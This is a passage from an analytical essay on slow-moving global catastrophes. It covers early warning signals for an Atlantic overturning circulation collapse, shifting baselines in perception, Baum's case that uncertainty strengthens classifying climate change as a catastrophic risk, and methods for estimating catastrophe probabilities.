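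The researchers also knew that a large change had followed in each of these cases, so the cases don't show how often the same signals appear when no large change follows. Suppose 5 of 100 systems are approaching a tipping point, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It will appear in 4 of the systems approaching a tipping point and 19 of the others, so only 17% of the signals will be correct warnings.

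### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The best-known attempt to use these signals for a future collapse concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. The AMOC may have a tipping point because it partly sustains itself. The currents bring salty water north, the salt helps make the water dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the currents going. If meltwater dilutes the northern ocean, the currents weaken and bring less salt, which weakens them further. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) states that a large weakening would push the tropical rain belts south, with severe effects on ecosystems and societies.

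Direct measurements of the circulation cover less than three decades and have not yet shown a significant weakening. For a longer record, researchers use "fingerprints", patterns of temperature or saltiness that they expect to change with the strength of the currents. In 2021 the climate scientist Niklas Boers reported early warning signals in eight such fingerprints.

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated a date for the collapse. They assumed that the circulation was approaching a common type of tipping point, fitted the equations for that type to about 150 years of sea surface temperatures, and calculated when the circulation would lose its stability. They estimated that this would happen around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. They acknowledged that the record only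 marginally meets the conditions for an early warning. The record has to be long enough to detect a change in the signals before the circulation reaches the tipping point or a random disturbance tips it early.

Part of the apparent warning may come from how people have measured the ocean. *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023) points out that Boers's method needs more than 120 years of data, but observations were very sparse before the 1950s. The standard salinity dataset fills gaps with typical values, which hardly vary, so its variance rose as measurements became more common, even where the ocean had not changed. Sampling a climate model in the same patchy way could produce a warning signal in a simulation that had none. The critique also found that two of the eight fingerprints had the wrong sign. Shin and colleagues reply that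 slowing down remains significant in various fingerprints after researchers allow for measurement error and changing coverage.

Even if the signals are real, they may not be good enough to predict when the circulation will tip. *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr, Boers and colleagues, 2024) explains why. An extrapolation assumes that the circulation will keep losing stability in the way the equations describe, and that one fingerprint represents the whole circulation. It also depends on how the makers of the dataset filled gaps in the data. When Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with different fingerprints and datasets, the predicted tipping times ranged from 2050 to 8065. They argue that this kind of uncertainty affects any such forecast, even for a system that is approaching a tipping point.

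One response is to look for a warning sign based more directly on the physics of the circulation. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) argues for this partly because temperature fingerprints may not represent the circulation well. Shin and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2025. In four datasets, they found rising autocorrelation in the surface temperature of the eastern subpolar Atlantic. The signal emerged in the 1990s in the observations but not until the 2040s in a leading climate model, and this difference needs to be explained.

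They explained it by the net amount of fresh water the circulation brings into the Atlantic. While the circulation brings fresh water in, any weakening lets salt build up, which helps the currents recover. Once it carries fresh water out, any weakening leaves more fresh water in the Atlantic, which weakens the currents further. In the 1990s the real circulation brought in about 0.1 million cubic metres of fresh water per second, and the simulated one 0.22 million. The simulated figure falls to the real 1990s level around 2050, about when the model's own warning signal appears. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model is too stable and that the real circulation could tip much earlier than such models suggest.

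This is better evidence than a statistical signal alone, because a physical measure supports the same conclusion. But it relies heavily on one climate model, and most simulations of global warming do not show a sudden collapse this century. Shin and colleagues also say that nobody should use these indicators to calculate a date for a collapse. The eastern subpolar Atlantic has probably become less stable, but it is much less certain that the whole circulation is approaching collapse.

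Simulations also suggest that a usable warning might come late. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compares 50,000 simulated records in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed with 50,000 in which it did not. Two hundred years before the collapse, the standard indicators distinguished the two groups no better than chance. The circulation usually weakened before a collapse, but the two groups remained statistically indistinguishable until shortly before the tipping point.

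### False alarms, missed alarms and silent collapses

*Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) explains why failures of early warning may be hard to avoid. Early warning theory assumes that pressure on a system grows slowly enough for the system to keep adjusting, but greenhouse gas levels are rising quickly compared with the deep ocean's response, which takes centuries. In Lohmann's simulations of a simple system under steadily growing pressure, autocorrelation and variance rose sharply only long after the tipping point. That result came from averaging 10,000 runs, whereas researchers have only one real ocean to study. When they work from a single record, they must first remove its long-term trend, which also removes much of the signal.

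False alarms can occur because variance also rises for harmless reasons, such as a change in a natural oscillation. Researchers who searched a simulated collapse for places where variance increases have found about as many where it decreases, so anyone who looks at enough regions will find a warning somewhere. A real signal may also point to a minor change, because slowing down doesn't reveal which state comes next. In some models only part of the Atlantic circulation stops, and in simulations the Greenland ice sheet has four alternative stable states, including ones in which only the north or the south has melted.

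Researchers can also miss a warning by watching the wrong variable. In several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no early warning signal before the circulation collapses, even though it seems the obvious variable to watch. Chance also affects whether a system tips. Lohmann describes climate simulations that start almost identically and show the same signals, but only some of them tip.

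Some collapses would give no such signal. A large enough shock can make a system collapse even if it has not lost any stability first. Rapid change can also push a system into another state before the pressure on it is high enough to make its old state unstable. And some systems decline without a tipping point. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that a large analysis of field data could rarely detect thresholds in how ecosystems respond to pressure. Because ecosystems vary and adapt, their response may be gradual. The same could be true of a society that loses 0.29% of its population every year, and its decline could then be recognised only by measuring the trend, which is slow.

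Lohmann sees a catch-22 in early warning signals. They are attractive because they are supposed to work for any system near a tipping point, without a realistic model. But researchers need a realistic model to tell whether a signal reflects slowing down and what would happen next. They also cannot test the method on earlier cases of the same kind, as they can with earthquakes and market crashes. Lohmann still thinks the signals can be useful as one line of evidence, if theory, physical understanding, models and observations all agree. Even if researchers miss the tipping point, it may not always be too late, because some systems stay near their old state for a long time after crossing it and could return if the pressure eased.

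A gradual catastrophe is harder to recognise in a society. The Pueblo study was possible because tree rings date each timber to a year, and few societies have left a record like that. Modern countries produce far more data, but they often change their definitions and methods. Without equations that describe a society, researchers can also only guess which variable to watch.

### Baselines that move

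Frogs try to leave slowly heated water, contrary to the popular story that they stay in it until they die. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs gradually and found that a healthy one tried to escape when the water reached about 25°C. Only a frog whose brain he had removed stayed. The evidence that people overlook gradual change is better, though less dramatic than the story.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called the shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measures change against the fish stocks at the start of its career. When the next generation starts work, the stocks are smaller, and those smaller stocks become the new baseline. A large loss over a century can then look like several modest ones. Pauly noted that old anecdotes might help correct this. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained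 in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden.

Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Few of the young fishers knew that large fish had ever been common. Photographs from Key West, Florida, show how complete such an adjustment can be. Loren McClenachan measured the trophy fish in tourists' pictures taken there since the 1950s and found that their average weight had fallen from about 20 kilograms to 2.3. Tourists in the later pictures still paid about as much for the trip, after adjusting for inflation.

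Researchers distinguish generational amnesia, in which young people never learn what conditions used to be like, from personal amnesia, in which people forget what they experienced. The Mexican interviews are evidence of generational amnesia, since the old fishers did remember. The distinction matters for a catastrophe that takes eighty years, because hardly anyone alive at the end would remember the beginning, however good people's memories were.

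Jared Diamond used the similar term "creeping normalcy" in *Collapse* for slow trends that people miss because each year is only slightly worse than the last. One of his examples was Rapa Nui, where he supposed the islanders hardly noticed the forest disappearing because it took so long. His guess is reasonable, but nobody recorded what the islanders noticed.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

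Modern data let researchers measure how fast a baseline moves. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues analysed more than two billion location-tagged Twitter posts written in the United States between 2014 and 2016. People wrote more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year, but less if similar temperatures had occurred there in recent years. From this pattern, Moore's team estimated that people judge what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, so unusual temperatures stop being remarkable after about five years.

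Suppose, as before, that a measurement rises by 0.05 a year with random variation of 1. A scientist who keeps the original baseline will see a change of 5 after a century, but someone who always compares the present with five years ago will only ever see a change of 0.25, which is too small to notice among the random variation. Using climate projections, Moore and colleagues similarly found that the warming people would find remarkable might stay close to zero throughout this century.

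If people had adapted to the new temperatures, there would be less to worry about. Moore and colleagues checked whether they had by measuring how positive or negative the language of the posts was. Extreme temperatures kept making the language more negative even after people had stopped mentioning them. This suggests that the weather still bothered people but no longer seemed worth discussing.

The study measured only what people post, and Twitter users are not typical of the population. People also learn about climate change from the news and at school, so someone who never remarks on a warm winter may still know that winters have become warmer. The result is more worrying for processes that no one measures or reports, because people can learn about those only from personal experience.

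### Showing a gradual change as a sudden one

The way researchers display a trend also affects whether people notice it. In 2025 Grace Liu and colleagues published experiments in which people learned about a lakeside town that was getting warmer. One group saw a graph of the town's winter temperatures over several decades. The other saw the same warming as a record of whether the lake froze each winter. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, on a scale from 1 to 10.

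Across the main experiments, with 799 participants, those who saw the lake data gave ratings that were 0.40 standard deviations higher, with a 95% range from 0.26 to 0.54. This is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who saw the lake data would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments with 398 people and a computer model of their judgements suggested that this happens because a row of frozen winters followed by mostly unfrozen ones looks like a sudden break, even when the temperature has risen smoothly.

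The lake data were accurate, and Liu and colleagues did not select years to exaggerate the change. But the display works by making people see a break that isn't in the climate, so it may give them a better sense of how much has changed and a wrong idea of when. Either-or data also count a winter that barely froze the lake the same as a very cold one, so a statistician testing for a trend would usually prefer temperatures, which contain more information. Participants also saw several decades at once, so the experiments tested how people read graphs rather than what they notice while living through the change.

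### When the present already seems catastrophic

If baselines shift, we would expect people to underestimate how bad things have become. Yet *The importance of statusquotastrophe—and social science research* (Baum, January 2026) discusses research finding that many Americans believe the status quo is already catastrophic. Evidently, these people either have not come to see present conditions as normal or see them as both normal and catastrophic.

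When people say conditions are catastrophic, what that shows about decline depends on what they are comparing the present with. Someone who remembers a secure job and a cheap house may have noticed a deterioration that younger people miss. Someone else may be comparing the country with what it could afford to provide, and by that standard conditions could seem catastrophic even if they had not changed for fifty years. Others may use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller harms than risk analysts do. A survey that asks only whether things are catastrophic can't separate these groups.

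Risk analysts have to choose a baseline for counting deaths. A severity threshold that counts only deaths above the number that would have occurred anyway excludes deaths from existing hunger and preventable disease, however many there are. This is sensible for measuring whether a new process is doing harm, but a finding of "no global catastrophe" then does not address objections to conditions that already existed.

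Baum's work on American politics shows how late a gradual decline can be recognised and how much its assessment depends on the starting date. After the 2024 election, Baum began to study the decline of democracy in the United States and traced much of it back half a century, to around the 1970s, when the political culture started to become more individualistic and more accepting of inequality and corruption. An analyst who measured from the 1950s, when southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting, would find a large democratic gain before the decline began.

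## Does greater uncertainty make a slow process more of a catastrophic risk?

An analyst who cannot date a decline, separate its causes or tell it apart from noise will have only a rough idea of how bad it may become. In the 2024 paper on climate change, Baum argues that the less anyone knows about how severe a process will be, the stronger the case for putting it on the list of global catastrophic risks.

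### The argument step by step

As before, let S be the severity of a process and S_T the severity threshold, such as the death of 25% of humanity. In Baum's analysis, the process is a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance that S exceeds S_T.

Baum considers two kinds of probability distribution for S. A bounded distribution has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the distance between them measures the uncertainty. A process that experts are sure will kill between 2% and 8% of humanity is not a GCR by the 25% threshold, but it becomes a GCR if they can say only that it will kill between 0% and 30%. Baum concedes that a range can also widen only at the bottom. A range of 0% to 8% is more uncertain than 2% to 8%, but its top is no closer to the threshold.

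If a risk's distribution has no upper limit, as with the normal distribution, there is some chance of exceeding any threshold, so the risk is trivially a global catastrophic risk (GCR). Baum counts a risk as a nontrivial GCR only if the chance of exceeding the threshold is at least some minimum, P_min. A larger standard deviation, which here means greater uncertainty, usually puts more probability above the threshold.

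Baum therefore counts a risk as a GCR until someone shows that its severity cannot exceed the threshold, and as a nontrivial one until someone shows that this could happen only in very rare cases. Nobody has shown either for climate change, so Baum classes it as a nontrivial GCR, without estimating how large it is. Baum assumes that analysts can draw a probability distribution, which some theories of uncertainty deny for processes this poorly understood.

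### When more uncertainty means less risk

For a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s, the chance of exceeding the threshold is:

P(S > S_T) = 1 − Φ((S_T − m)/s)

Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lies less than z standard deviations above its average. With a threshold of 25%, the results are:

| Expected share of humanity killed | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 25% |
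|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 0.003% |
| 5% | 10 points | 2.3% |
| 30% | 5 points | 84% |
| 30% | 10 points | 69% |

When the expected toll is 5%, doubling the standard deviation makes a global catastrophe about 700 times as likely. When the expected toll is 30%, the same change makes a catastrophe less likely, because widening a normal distribution always moves the chance of exceeding the threshold towards 50%. Baum's argument therefore holds only if the expected toll is below the threshold. That is probably true of climate change, since few researchers expect it to kill a quarter of humanity.

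The shape of the distribution also matters. The normal distribution in the second row puts 31% of the probability below zero, but a death toll cannot be negative. A beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%, gives chances of about 0.6% and 5.6% for the first two rows, so greater uncertainty still raises the chance of a global catastrophe. Other shapes can reverse this effect. A process with a 20% chance of killing just over a quarter of humanity and an 80% chance of killing nobody has an expected toll of about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A process with a 5% chance of killing everybody and a 95% chance of killing nobody has the same expected toll and more than twice the standard deviation, 22 points, but its chance of causing a global catastrophe is 5% instead of 20%.

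It would also be a mistake to leave a risk off the list because research will probably show it to be small. Baum quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1992 that no scientific principle makes every alarming possibility turn out to be harmless. In the second row of the table, the risk is 2.3%. If a research programme is going to cut the standard deviation from 10 points to 5, nobody knows beforehand where the new average will fall. There is about an 88% chance that the researchers will estimate a lower risk than 2.3%, and a 12% chance that they will estimate a higher one, possibly much higher, but averaged over everything they might find, the risk is still 2.3%.

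### Two definitions that Baum rejects

Baum criticises definitions under which doubt about an outcome is a reason not to count the risk. In 2020 Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning all the futures still open to it. Baum objects that an event would not qualify if it left even a tiny chance of a good future. Ord noted that after 20°C of warming people could still survive the heat on some coasts and high ground, and found it hard to see how heat stress could pose an existential risk. Baum replies that people might fail to survive even where survival was possible. The cooler places might have poor soil or unsuitable terrain, and the writer Mark Lynas found few good options even at 5°C.

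Kemp (2023) similarly objects in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that Ord asked whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which is a different question from whether it could lead to human extinction.

This criticism of how Ord assessed heat stress is fair, but it is weaker when applied to his definition. Ord defined the catastrophe by its outcome, and a risk is a chance of that outcome, so doubt about the outcome lowers the probability without removing the risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000. Kemp considers that number largely baseless, but in giving it, Ord counted climate change as a risk despite his doubt about the outcome. Ord and Cotton-Barratt's 2015 definition, which is based on lost expected value, also allows for a slight chance of recovery.

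The other definition comes from a 2021 paper by SJ Beard, Lauren Holt and colleagues. For a change to present a credible risk of global catastrophe, they required at least one of four things:

- It is so profound that adaptation is impossible.
- It is so rapid that adaptation is not feasible.
- It is so complex that people cannot achieve the coordination they would need.
- It works against people's efforts to adapt.

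Baum points out that the first three exclude any risk to which people have even a slight chance of adapting. Read literally, they would exclude nearly everything. Baum finds the fourth ambiguous, but it fits a slow process best. Beard, Holt and colleagues illustrate it with a "death spiral" in which ecological damage reduces harvests, food shortages contribute to conflict, and the resulting disorder makes the damage harder to stop. People could adapt at any point in the spiral, but adapting would get harder the longer they waited.

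### The comparison with nuclear winter

Beard, Holt and colleagues also wrote that nobody had found a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change could cause a global catastrophe. They contrasted this with nuclear winter, for which the astronomer Carl Sagan had described such a mechanism in 1983. Baum reexamined Sagan's evidence and found it weaker than its reputation suggests. Sagan's claim that the cold would ruin agriculture relied on a private communication with two people. Later researchers used detailed crop models, but mostly for smaller wars, and hardly anyone has studied what nuclear winter would do to economies and governments. Nuclear winter would also fail the first three criteria, because people could heat their homes, eat stored food and produce some food without sunlight.

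Baum concludes that global warming and nuclear war have the same structure, with a simple mechanism in their extreme forms and a long chain of events in their moderate ones. For example, the physician Ira Helfand suggested that famine after a small nuclear war could lead to epidemics. Uncertainty is therefore greatest for moderate warming and small nuclear wars, where the outcome depends most on how people respond.

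This is a good answer to Beard, Holt and colleagues, since a missing mechanism is no reason to list one hazard and leave out the other. It doesn't show that the two are equally dangerous, and Baum doesn't claim they are. Extreme nuclear war could also come about more easily than extreme warming. Two governments could fire thousands of nuclear weapons within a day, whereas 10°C of warming would require very high emissions far into the future or much stronger natural feedbacks than scientists expect. The case for climate change as a global catastrophic risk this century therefore rests mostly on moderate warming and long causal chains.

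### How fat is the tail?

The chance of crossing a high threshold depends heavily on how quickly the probability falls at the extreme end of the distribution, its tail. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values quickly become almost impossible. In a fat-tailed one they remain merely unlikely. Here are two invented distributions of warming that agree at 5°C:

| Warming above | Thin tail (average 3°C, standard deviation 1°C) | Fat tail (chance falls with the cube of warming) |
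|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 6°C | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| 8°C | 0.00003% | 0.56% |
| 10°C | about 1 in 800 billion | 0.28% |

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued, in what he called the "dismal theorem", that a fat tail could dominate any comparison of the costs and benefits of climate policy. In a simplified version, damage grows with the fourth power of warming. Going from 5°C to 10°C then multiplies the damage by 16 but, in the fat-tailed distribution, divides the probability by only 8. Each further doubling of warming adds more to the expected damage than the one before, so the total has no limit. BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, an essay by Weitzman's co-author Gernot Wagner, argues on this basis that unlikely but extreme outcomes may matter more than all the others combined.

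William Nordhaus, another economist, used a similar approach in 2012 and concluded that climate change might not be "dismal" in Weitzman's sense, for the world or for single countries. Weitzman's theorem holds only if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail and losses can grow without limit. The second condition is hard to defend. Weitzman's equation assigns a welfare of minus infinity to a society that consumes nothing. Baum considers this a serious flaw, because people who consume nothing are presumably dead and their welfare is zero.

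If losses have an upper limit, a 0.28% chance of more than 10°C of warming can add at most 0.28% of that limit to the expected loss. This could still justify a great deal of spending, but it no longer automatically outweighs everything else. A death toll cannot exceed 100% of humanity, so the dismal theorem cannot settle whether a slow process is a GCR. The fatness of the tail still matters, because it can make the difference between a 1 in 200 chance of crossing the threshold and a 1 in several million chance.

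### *Climate Endgame* and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues, like Baum, that uncertainty should lead to precaution rather than complacency. It proposes a research programme on how warming could cause a global catastrophe, and gives several signs that it might. In the four main maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. By 2070, about two billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with 30 million today.

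They also gave an 18% chance that climate sensitivity, the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is above 4.5°C. This looks too high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives at least a 66% chance that sensitivity is between 2.5°C and 4°C. If the remaining probability is split evenly above and below that range, the chance that sensitivity is above 4°C is at most 17%, and the chance that it is above 4.5°C is lower still.

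Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), agreed that researchers should study catastrophic warming but objected to the scenario behind some of these numbers. The figure of two billion people comes from a scenario that assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy as late as 2100. They considered 2.1°C to 3.5°C a more plausible range, even for fairly high emissions. Economists estimate that this much warming would reduce world output in 2100 by about 2% to 15%. Even under the IPCC's most pessimistic economic assumptions, income per person more than doubles in most countries. A country whose income doubled and then fell by 15% would still be 70% richer than today. Burgess and colleagues also disagree with Kemp, Xu and colleagues about whether researchers neglect high warming. Kemp's group replied that counting mentions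 of scenarios is a poor way to measure this.

Newer projections support Burgess and colleagues on the amount of warming. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C by 2100 under current policies, with a range from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. The projection a year earlier was slightly lower, at 2.6°C, according to Beament's *World goes over climate cliff* (2026). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) lowered its projection for current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Its 2026 report again gives 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The 2026 report also describes passing 1.5°C as unavoidable, and warming on its lowest path peaks at about 1.7°C to 1.8°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

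The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* puts most worst-case estimates of warming this century at 3°C or less, and accuses climate advocates of responding to this good news by lowering the threshold for catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C. The first claim is too strong, because Climate Action Tracker's range extends to 3.4°C. Warming would also continue after 2100 under current policies, and a slow catastrophe need not happen this century. The accusation would be fair if advocates had lowered the threshold only to keep people alarmed, but there can be good reasons to lower it. Kemp reports that the IPCC's experts have rated the risk at any given temperature higher in each successive report.

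Narrowing the range of possible temperatures also removes only part of the uncertainty about deaths. Beard and Kemp (2024) argue in *Existential Change* that 3°C could be manageable in a cooperative and fairly equal world with good technology, and catastrophic in a divided and heavily armed one. Suppose the cooperative world is 80% likely and 3°C would have a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe there, while the divided world is 20% likely and the chance there would be 10%. The overall risk is about 2.1%, and almost all of it comes from the divided world. Predicting the temperature to a tenth of a degree would hardly change that figure.

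The economic estimates are similarly limited because they mainly describe the middle of the distribution. If an analyst used them to lower the expected death toll from 5% to 1% but kept the standard deviation at 10 points, the chance of exceeding 25% would fall from 2.3% to 0.8%. If the analyst also reduced the standard deviation to 5 points, that chance would fall below one in a million. But Burgess and colleagues describe the economic future as highly uncertain, so the estimates probably don't justify so narrow a spread.

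### Does almost anything count?

Baum's rule has the awkward consequence that ignorance alone can put a process on the list of catastrophic risks. Microplastics, falling sperm counts and the spread of a new social habit would all qualify, because so few people have studied whether they could end in a global catastrophe that nobody has ruled it out.

Giving every such trend a modest probability by default would predict far more catastrophes than have occurred. If an analyst listed 1,000 poorly understood trends and gave each a 1% chance per century of causing a global catastrophe, we should expect ten global catastrophes every century. If the trends were independent, the chance of a century with none would be about 1 in 23,000. Yet nothing killed a quarter of humanity in the twentieth century. The lack of past catastrophes is poor evidence about any one growing danger, but it shows that 1%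 would be far too high for most trends on such a long list, unless nearly all of them were new.

Baum can reply that the rule only puts a risk on the list and does not assign it a number. That reply works for trivial risks, but calling a risk nontrivial requires a value for P_min, and Baum doesn't give one. The chance in the first row of the table of death tolls was 0.003%. An analyst would dismiss such a risk with P_min set at 1% but not with it set at 0.001%.

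The burden of proof should also depend on how people use the list. If listing a process leads only to further study, a mistake wastes some researchers' time. Burgess and colleagues give examples of mistakes that did far more harm, in which inaccurate forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation programmes and China's one-child policy. It is therefore reasonable to require little evidence before studying a possible catastrophe and much more before taking drastic measures against it.

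Beard and Kemp avoid the problem by rejecting the yes-or-no question. They think analysts should instead ask how much climate change adds to the overall risk in a given kind of world. If the chance of a global catastrophe this century were 6% with further warming and 4% without it, warming would add two percentage points, however it was classified. Baum comes close to this view in his summary of the 2024 paper, where he describes climate change as possibly one part of a larger series of events that would not have ended in catastrophe without it. Asking how much risk warming adds suits slow processes well, but the answer requires an estimate of the risk in a world without further warming.

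### Long chains and many chains

Another objection is that moderate warming can cause a global catastrophe only if many things go wrong in turn. A chain of five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, has only a 3% chance of reaching the end. Kemp imagines a longer chain that ends in human extinction. Warming of 4°C leads the NATO countries to start stratospheric aerosol injection, which raises international tensions. A nuclear war then stops the injections, the temperature rises quickly, and new diseases and an escaped smallpox virus kill the survivors, who have no easily accessible fossil fuels left to rebuild industry. If such a story has eight steps at 50% each, its probability is 0.4%. Each added detail makes the story less likely, even if it makes it more vivid. Kemp offers it as speculation, not a forecast.

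A low probability for one chain doesn't settle the matter, however, because there may be many others. With twenty independent chains of five steps, the chance that at least one runs to the end is 47%. That total is very sensitive to the probability of each step:

| Chance of each step | One chain of five steps | At least one of twenty independent chains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 47% |
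| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |

The chains are also unlikely to be independent. Many would start with the same failed harvests or include the same war between major powers. If all twenty share their first step, the 47% falls to 36%. If they share the first four and differ only in the last, it falls to about 6%. If they are all the same route under different names, the true figure is still 3%. Nobody has a complete list of chains or a reliable probability for most of their steps, so both sides can get the answer they expect by choosing how finely to divide the story into chains and steps.

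### Time to adapt

The best reason to doubt that a slow process will become catastrophic may be that people have time to adapt. Over eighty years, farmers can change crops, and cities can move or build defences. Critics of Beard, Holt and colleagues made this point about food. Studies forecast that crop yields will rise by 25% to 150% by 2050, while typical estimates of the loss from even 5°C of warming are no more than about 20% for major crops. A 20% loss would cancel out the smallest forecast gain (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), but with the largest gain yields would still double. These figures are averages, however, and Beard, Holt and colleagues were more concerned about sudden disruptions to a food system already under stress.

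The historical record supports the optimists so far. The Breakthrough Institute essay reports that deaths per person from extreme weather have fallen by a factor of at least 25 over about a century, while the world warmed by more than a degree. Such counts probably miss many deaths from heat. Kemp and colleagues say official figures in the United States systematically underestimate these. Climate Action Tracker lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among the recent effects of climate change, so even a rich region has not fully adapted. But that is fewer than one in ten thousand Europeans, far below a quarter of the population.

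How far people fall behind depends on the speed of the change and on how long they take to respond:

Shortfall = rate of change × delay

If the temperature rises by 0.2°C per decade and a new sea wall or crop variety takes twenty years to develop, people are prepared for a climate 0.4°C cooler than the one they have. If aerosol injections stopped and the temperature rose by 2°C per decade, the same delay would leave them 4°C behind. But slow change can lengthen the delay. People stop remarking on unusual temperatures after about five years, and a weak trend may take decades to become distinguishable from natural variation. If people wait thirty years before starting work, the total delay is fifty years, and at 0.2°C per decade the shortfall grows from 0.4°C to 1°C.

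By this calculation, slowness still helps, since 1°C is much less than 4°C. The shortfall also stays the same however warm the world eventually becomes, provided that the rate and the delay do not change and people can keep adapting. But a tipping point could speed up warming after decades at a steady rate, and a poor country may run out of money or cooler land long before the heat exceeds what the human body can stand.

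## Which methods give usable estimates, and how good are they?

Judging whether people can adapt to a slow process in time requires estimates of how fast it will move, how bad it will get and how they will respond. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox compare ten methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard and rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the little evidence there is. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt. Accessibility is whether a small research group could use it, and utility is whether the results are credible and help people set priorities.

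| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
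| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinion surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

In the 2020 reply, Baum concluded that the easier a method is to use, the poorer its results. The table largely supports this. The doomsday argument, an analytical argument, estimates how long humanity will last from our position among all the humans who will ever live. Anyone can use it, but its versions give estimates ranging from a chance below 2.5% that humanity will end within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will end within a century. Toy models, which are very simple calculations, can be just as inconsistent. Two teams used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their estimates differed by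 a factor of more than ten million.

However, some methods that are hard to use, such as weighted surveys, still score poorly. The ratings are also informal judgements by three researchers, who made them when some of the methods had hardly been tried on catastrophes. Beard and colleagues replied to Baum that better results do not always take much more work. For example, their survey mentions evidence that one hour of training in probability noticeably improves people's forecasts. Yet 45% of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, and few of the people giving opinions seem to have had such training.

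Only two of the ten methods, extrapolation and fault trees, strictly require a discrete event. Extrapolation needs past events that can be counted, or at least a chain of steps that can be dated. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as a mistaken missile launch, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it, so the analyst must first define that failure. Prediction markets and weighted surveys need questions with a clear answer by some date, so that someone can pay the winning traders or score the experts, but these questions can be about a state of the world, such as the population in 2040.

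The other methods can also deal with states. In a Bayesian network, each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes, and a variable can be a state rather than an event. But the arrows from causes to effects cannot form a loop. If hunger causes conflict and conflict causes hunger, the analyst needs a separate copy of each variable for every period, and each copy needs its own probabilities.

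### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram joins variables with arrows and can show circles of cause and effect directly. A plus sign on an arrow means the two variables change in the same direction, and a minus sign means they change in opposite directions. Suppose hunger leads to conflict (+), conflict reduces food production (−), and higher food production reduces hunger (−). More hunger then leads to still more hunger, so the loop is reinforcing. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. In one balancing loop, high food prices lead farmers to plant more, which brings prices down.

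In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) built a diagram of how climate change could lead to societal collapse through food shortages. No modern society has collapsed in the way ancient ones did, so they looked for studies of starvation, deaths in conflict, and emigration as substitutes. They searched about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 or later. They drew a separate diagram for each study, which gave about 950 variables and 1,150 links in total, and then merged similar variables. The final diagram has 39 variables, 105 links and about 32,000 feedback loops. Thicker arrows show links supported by more studies, and an arrow's colour shows the method those studies used.

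The result is a useful guide to what researchers have studied. Twenty of the 41 studies concern conflict, and most of these are statistical. Twelve concern emigration and nine starvation, and most of these rely on interviews or surveys. Richards and colleagues found no study that connected any of the three to collapse itself. About half of the studies cover less than a decade, so they provide little evidence about damage that takes generations to build up.

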